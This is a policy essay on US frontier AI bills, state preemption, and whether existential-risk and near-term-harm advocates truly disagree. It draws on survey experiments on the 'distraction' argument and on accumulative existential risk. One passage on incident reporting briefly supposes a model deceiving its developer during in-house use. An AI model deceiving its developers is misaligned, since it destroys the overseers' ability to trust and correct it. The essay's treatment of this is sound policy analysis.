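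In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private auditors could take over part of the work once there were enough good ones, but the government would always decide whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

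ARI's treatment of state law is the plan's best feature. A developer that met a federal requirement would automatically satisfy a state requirement on the same conduct, if the federal one was at least as protective. This would eliminate duplicate paperwork while still letting states such as California set stricter rules, though developers would have less certainty than under a full federal override. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also argues that states should keep their full powers until strong federal rules are in place, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's timing gap.

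Supporters of broader preemption think the FRONTIER Act leaves too much to the states. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing, and that a federal statute must replace it. The cost is real, but the Act would override frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois that are already much alike, while leaving in place state rules on automated decisions, which differ far more. The bill therefore makes more sense as a way to put one competent regulator in charge of catastrophic risk than as a way to spare businesses from conflicting rules.

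Preemption also divides the parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while ARI objects to the FRONTIER Act's version from the other direction. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

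Any bill that has not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could still veto a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though the election could also bring a federal standard.

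## Do the two camps really disagree?

Existential-risk advocates and near-term-harm advocates often campaign for different laws, but they may still agree about what the law should target. They really disagree about targets only if they would continue to disagree after accepting the same facts and having enough money, staff and legislative time for everything they wanted.

A new AI regulator with 100 staff would have to divide them between testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and enforcing discrimination law against employers and lenders that use AI. An existential-risk advocate might want 80 testers and 20 enforcers, while a near-term-harm advocate might want 10 testers and 90 enforcers. With 170 staff, the regulator could have 80 testers and 90 enforcers. That would end the argument if the two advocates disagreed only about priorities, but not if one of them thought the other's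 staff would do harm.

The two people could have reached their numbers through different beliefs about the facts, different values, different political strategies, or different views about whom to trust.

### Facts and values

Suppose both people learned that, without testing, the chance of an AI disaster killing 100 million people in the next ten years was one in ten million. That is 10 expected deaths, and the existential-risk advocate would probably give up most of the testers. If the chance were one in ten, there would be 10 million expected deaths, and the near-term-harm advocate would probably ask for more testers. If both would change their minds, they mainly disagree about facts.

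Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that much of the dispute about advanced AI depends on whether large advances are possible soon. They also show how easily people mistake what is in dispute. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey of experts to argue that it was not close. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

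The regulator likewise needs to know how much one more tester would reduce the risk, which is different from how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% but thinks the available tests are useless should want very few testers.

Two people who accept the same numbers can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose a regulator has one staff member left to assign. That person could act against a medical tool that is failing patients from one ethnic group, saving ten lives a year, or test models and cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that cut is worth 80 expected lives. Someone who simply adds up expected lives will choose the testing. Someone who thinks a regulator's first duty is to people whom a company is already wronging may choose the patients. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two questions of value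 that could divide people here and that no experiment can settle: whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and whether we should help the worst off first.

Still, with one more member of staff, the regulator could do both jobs. Values lead to a real disagreement about targets only when a rule that serves one value damages another. For example, someone might object that limiting who may hold powerful models' weights concentrates power in a few companies. A bigger budget would not resolve that objection.

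### Strategy and trust

Campaigners also disagree about what will persuade voters and legislators. If a legislature promised to pass both a bill on frontier models and a bill on AI in hiring, whatever anyone said in public, and the camps then stopped criticising each other's messages, that would show their quarrel had been about strategy.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when campaigners talk about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. An existential-risk advocate could accept this and change their campaign messages while still supporting the same regulation.

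However, the message can affect what a law targets. A legislature that has heard mostly about lost jobs and children's mental health will probably write rules for employers and chatbots. If it passes a law on frontier models instead, voters may find that the law does nothing about the problem described in the advertisement.

Disagreements about trust are harder to resolve. Suppose a bill requires every frontier developer to pass an outside safety test before releasing a model. If someone's opinion of the bill depends on whether they think a civil rights group or a leading AI company wrote it, the issue is trust.

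Such a change of mind can be reasonable. The bill may leave open who chooses the testers, and a company that helped to write it may know how it plans to use that freedom. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. A near-term-harm advocate might refuse 100 extra testers even if they cost nothing, because testers from the AI companies who relied on them for access could end up endorsing dangerous products.

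So distrust may remain even with a larger budget, but it does not neatly separate the two camps. Existential-risk advocates were among the critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have let auditors certify themselves. Legislators can also reduce the problem by having the government pay the auditors, publishing the audit results, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they supervised.

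### The distraction argument

People who focus on AI's near-term harms often say that talk about extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

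- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians focus their bills on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms of today's AI. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

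Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute this more to the success of ChatGPT than to warnings about extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because worry about one danger can make people take others more seriously.

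Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the critique, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The critique is still useful, but some of its replies are better than others. An executive who says that only a few expert companies can manage a terrible danger gives governments a new reason to listen to those companies, even though executives were certainly powerful before anyone discussed extinction. The California example shows that a government can deal with both kinds of harm in one year, but not how many bills on present harms the state would have passed without the fight over SB 1047.

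Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias and toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

The argument has three steps: warnings about extinction draw people's attention, this leaves less attention for present harms, and legislators therefore do less about those harms. It doesn't depend on any claim about companies' motives. Researchers have tested the first two steps on the public.

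### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants saw no headlines. The others read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. In the first study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large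 the impact would be. In the third, they rated all of these.

Headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument also predicts that ratings of immediate harms will fall. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected those ratings, compared with reading nothing.

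| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the large number of comparisons. Only the increase in concern about immediate harms had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

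Perceived impact fell by 0.42 points in the second study, the only result that looks like distraction. The fall just missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. People in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about long exposure, because each person read five headlines once and answered immediately afterwards. The participants were volunteers from a survey website, balanced by sex and political ideology, and may differ from the public in other ways.

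*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

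### From public concern to legislation

A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which to address. Ministers, funders and experts could spend their time on extinction while voters remained just as worried about biased software, and the experiments would not detect this.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

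American state legislators introduced fewer than 200 bills on AI in 2023 and more than 1,200 in 2025, of which 145 became law, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In the first two months of 2026, they filed dozens of bills on chatbot safety in more than half the states. Warnings about extinction were prominent throughout this period, so they did not stop legislators from working on other harms. But the counts include trivial bills, and nobody can observe how many bills there would have been without the warnings.

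Connecticut looks more like a case of one target displacing another. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the state twice failed to pass a broad law covering both developers and deployers, then adopted a narrower one, SB 5, which regulates frontier developers and adds rules on chatbots and young people. But the broad version had already failed, so the frontier rules may not have displaced anything. In New York, the Senate passed a bill on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June, six months after the governor signed the state's frontier law. In Colorado, business opposition did much to weaken the discrimination rules.

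The evidence on funding is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis finding that organisations working on AI ethics still had funders and that searches for the subject had held steady or grown. Those findings don't show whether the organisations' share of the money fell. A better test would compare how legislatures, regulators and foundations divided their hours and budgets before and after a surge of news about extinction, but nobody seems to have published one.

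Judging by the record, talk of extinction is unlikely to have pushed present harms off the agenda, though it may have prevented some hearings on those harms or some grants for work on them.

### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reason

Several scholars think the division is a mistake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side has practical reasons to pay attention to the other. Policies and partnerships that begin with today's problems could affect how well society handles much more powerful AI, and people working on today's problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

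Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answer to one does not settle the others. A welfare agency's simple scoring software is not advanced, but it could deepen inequality for generations. Someone who studies that problem belongs in neither camp, and the labels can lead researchers to neglect it. This is a good reason to use the labels carefully, but it does not help a regulator decide how to divide 100 staff.

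*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that the camps cooperate without settling their differences. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people endorse the same rule for different reasons, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. The method suits urgent problems on which the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

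They suggest using it for rules on military AI, disinformation, surveillance and the publication of risky research. Two people could vote for the same limit on mass surveillance, one because police misuse it today and the other because a future government could use it to impose its values permanently.

Stix and Maas also think that division weakens researchers' influence on policy. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute about how far the technology could go, and Stix and Maas believe the field missed a chance to shape policy as a result. By contrast, scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These examples are suggestive, but three or four historical cases can't separate the effect of unity from other causes. The Cold War, for example, probably had more to do with the treaty than the scientists'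 agreement did.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement like this can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. Settling for it too early may end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The agreement may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything.

Incident reporting illustrates the last problem. Both camps could support a law that made companies report "serious AI incidents", but one would want it to cover a model that deceived its developer during in-house use, while the near-term-harm camp would want it to cover a wrongful arrest. SB 53 covers the deception in some circumstances but not the arrest, so a near-term-harm advocate who had backed the general idea would have gained very little. To reach a real agreement, the camps would have to agree on which incidents to list. A longer list is possible, because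 it would mostly require more staff at the regulator.

Some people in each camp would still refuse. An existential-risk advocate may believe that the effects of advanced AI will far outweigh today's problems, or that current rules will be useless for future systems. Stix and Maas reply that today's problems can leave society more vulnerable to later ones, and that many policies will last longer than the sceptics expect. A near-term-harm advocate may worry that negotiators will drop the rules on discrimination first when talks on a joint bill become difficult. That worry is reasonable, because far more businesses oppose those rules than oppose frontier rules.

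### Existential risk that builds up slowly

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways such a catastrophe could happen. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system suddenly destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

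To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a healthy society can recover from every shock except the kind that comes once in 1,000 years. Then fraud, unemployment and distrust weaken it until a once-in-50-years shock would destroy it. The yearly risk of collapse has risen from 0.1% to 2%, although no single AI system has become more dangerous.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and people can no longer tell which messages are genuine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation turns fear into riots, and governments that distrust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

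*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had made a related argument, that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If either argument is right, people whose main concern is existential risk have their own reason to care about some present harms.

The targets a law needs also depend on the type of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, regulators in different fields would watch for smaller harms and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. To prevent both, governments would need rules for models and applications.

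One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that harm spreads quickly than that the damage would be permanent.

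The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the theory's complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and means we should build better monitoring. That is a weak answer for a regulator that has to act now, because if almost any harm might contribute to a collapse, the theory gives little guidance about which to deal with first. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to find the critical thresholds and test the idea with simulations.

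The theory probably brings the camps closer together on some harms than on others. An existential-risk advocate who accepted it might move some of the regulator's 100 staff to protecting power grids or investigating disinformation. Biased hiring software would lead to the end of civilisation only through a much longer and less certain chain of events, so work on it might get no more staff than before. Near-term-harm advocates can also object that a rejected applicant deserves fair treatment whether or not that helps humanity survive.

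### The moratorium vote and its aftermath

The camps' actions are a better guide to whether they disagree than their theories, and in 2025 both faced the same threat. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions, including frontier-model laws like California's and discrimination laws like Colorado's. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

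Senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote also preserved states' power to regulate AI without deciding how they should use it. Nine days later, *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) described three frontier bills, in California, New York and Michigan, as the most significant state proposals. Those bills did little for people worried about AI in hiring or housing.

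The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that preceded the FRONTIER Act, was a harder test of whether the two camps disagree. It offered existential-risk advocates much of what they wanted, including outside checks of large frontier developers twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have overridden state laws on model development, including California's training-data disclosure law, which mainly serves near-term-harm advocates.

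Existential-risk advocates objected to the draft, though they might have accepted it if they cared only about their own target. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed it. The Alliance then joined AI Now, the research institute Data & Society and several large unions in signing Check My Ads' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*.

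The letter argues that a law can't separate the development of AI from its use as cleanly as the draft assumed. If a state bans chatbots from helping someone build a biological weapon, or bans lending software from discriminating by race, the developer may have to change how it trains the model. Companies could then claim in court that either rule regulates development. The letter overstates the problem a little, since a lender can often fix a biased system without retraining it, but long lawsuits are a real threat. That threat gives both camps a reason to defend the same state powers.

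Many others shared their opposition, so it was not a sign that they were especially close. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the Heritage Foundation and several family groups had formed a coalition to defend state protections. One coalition member, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, also signed the letter. Groups that want quite different laws can easily agree that Congress should not forbid all of those laws.

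The camps more often work separately when they promote their own laws. In Utah, the advocacy group Encode commissioned a poll on an AI safety bill and used the results in a mass texting campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. It ran a similar campaign in Tennessee with an allied group. Meanwhile, EPIC was pressing Colorado for stronger rules on automated decisions. This looks more like a division of labour than a conflict, since campaigning for one bill need not weaken the other.

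The two camps also overlap somewhat. Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group that signed the letter, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 with groups concerned about catastrophic risk.

The Great American AI Act came closer to dividing them, since people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about whether to accept a partial deal. The letter asked Congress to reject the bill outright, while the Institute for Law & AI wanted Congress to amend it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a similar split among Democrats, with some willing to compromise and others wanting sweeping regulation.

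A Senate draft in September offered more in return for overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years might give up many state protections for the power to block a model, but someone who expects the harm to come from landlords and employers would not. The talks were already in difficulty that month because senators disagreed about how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
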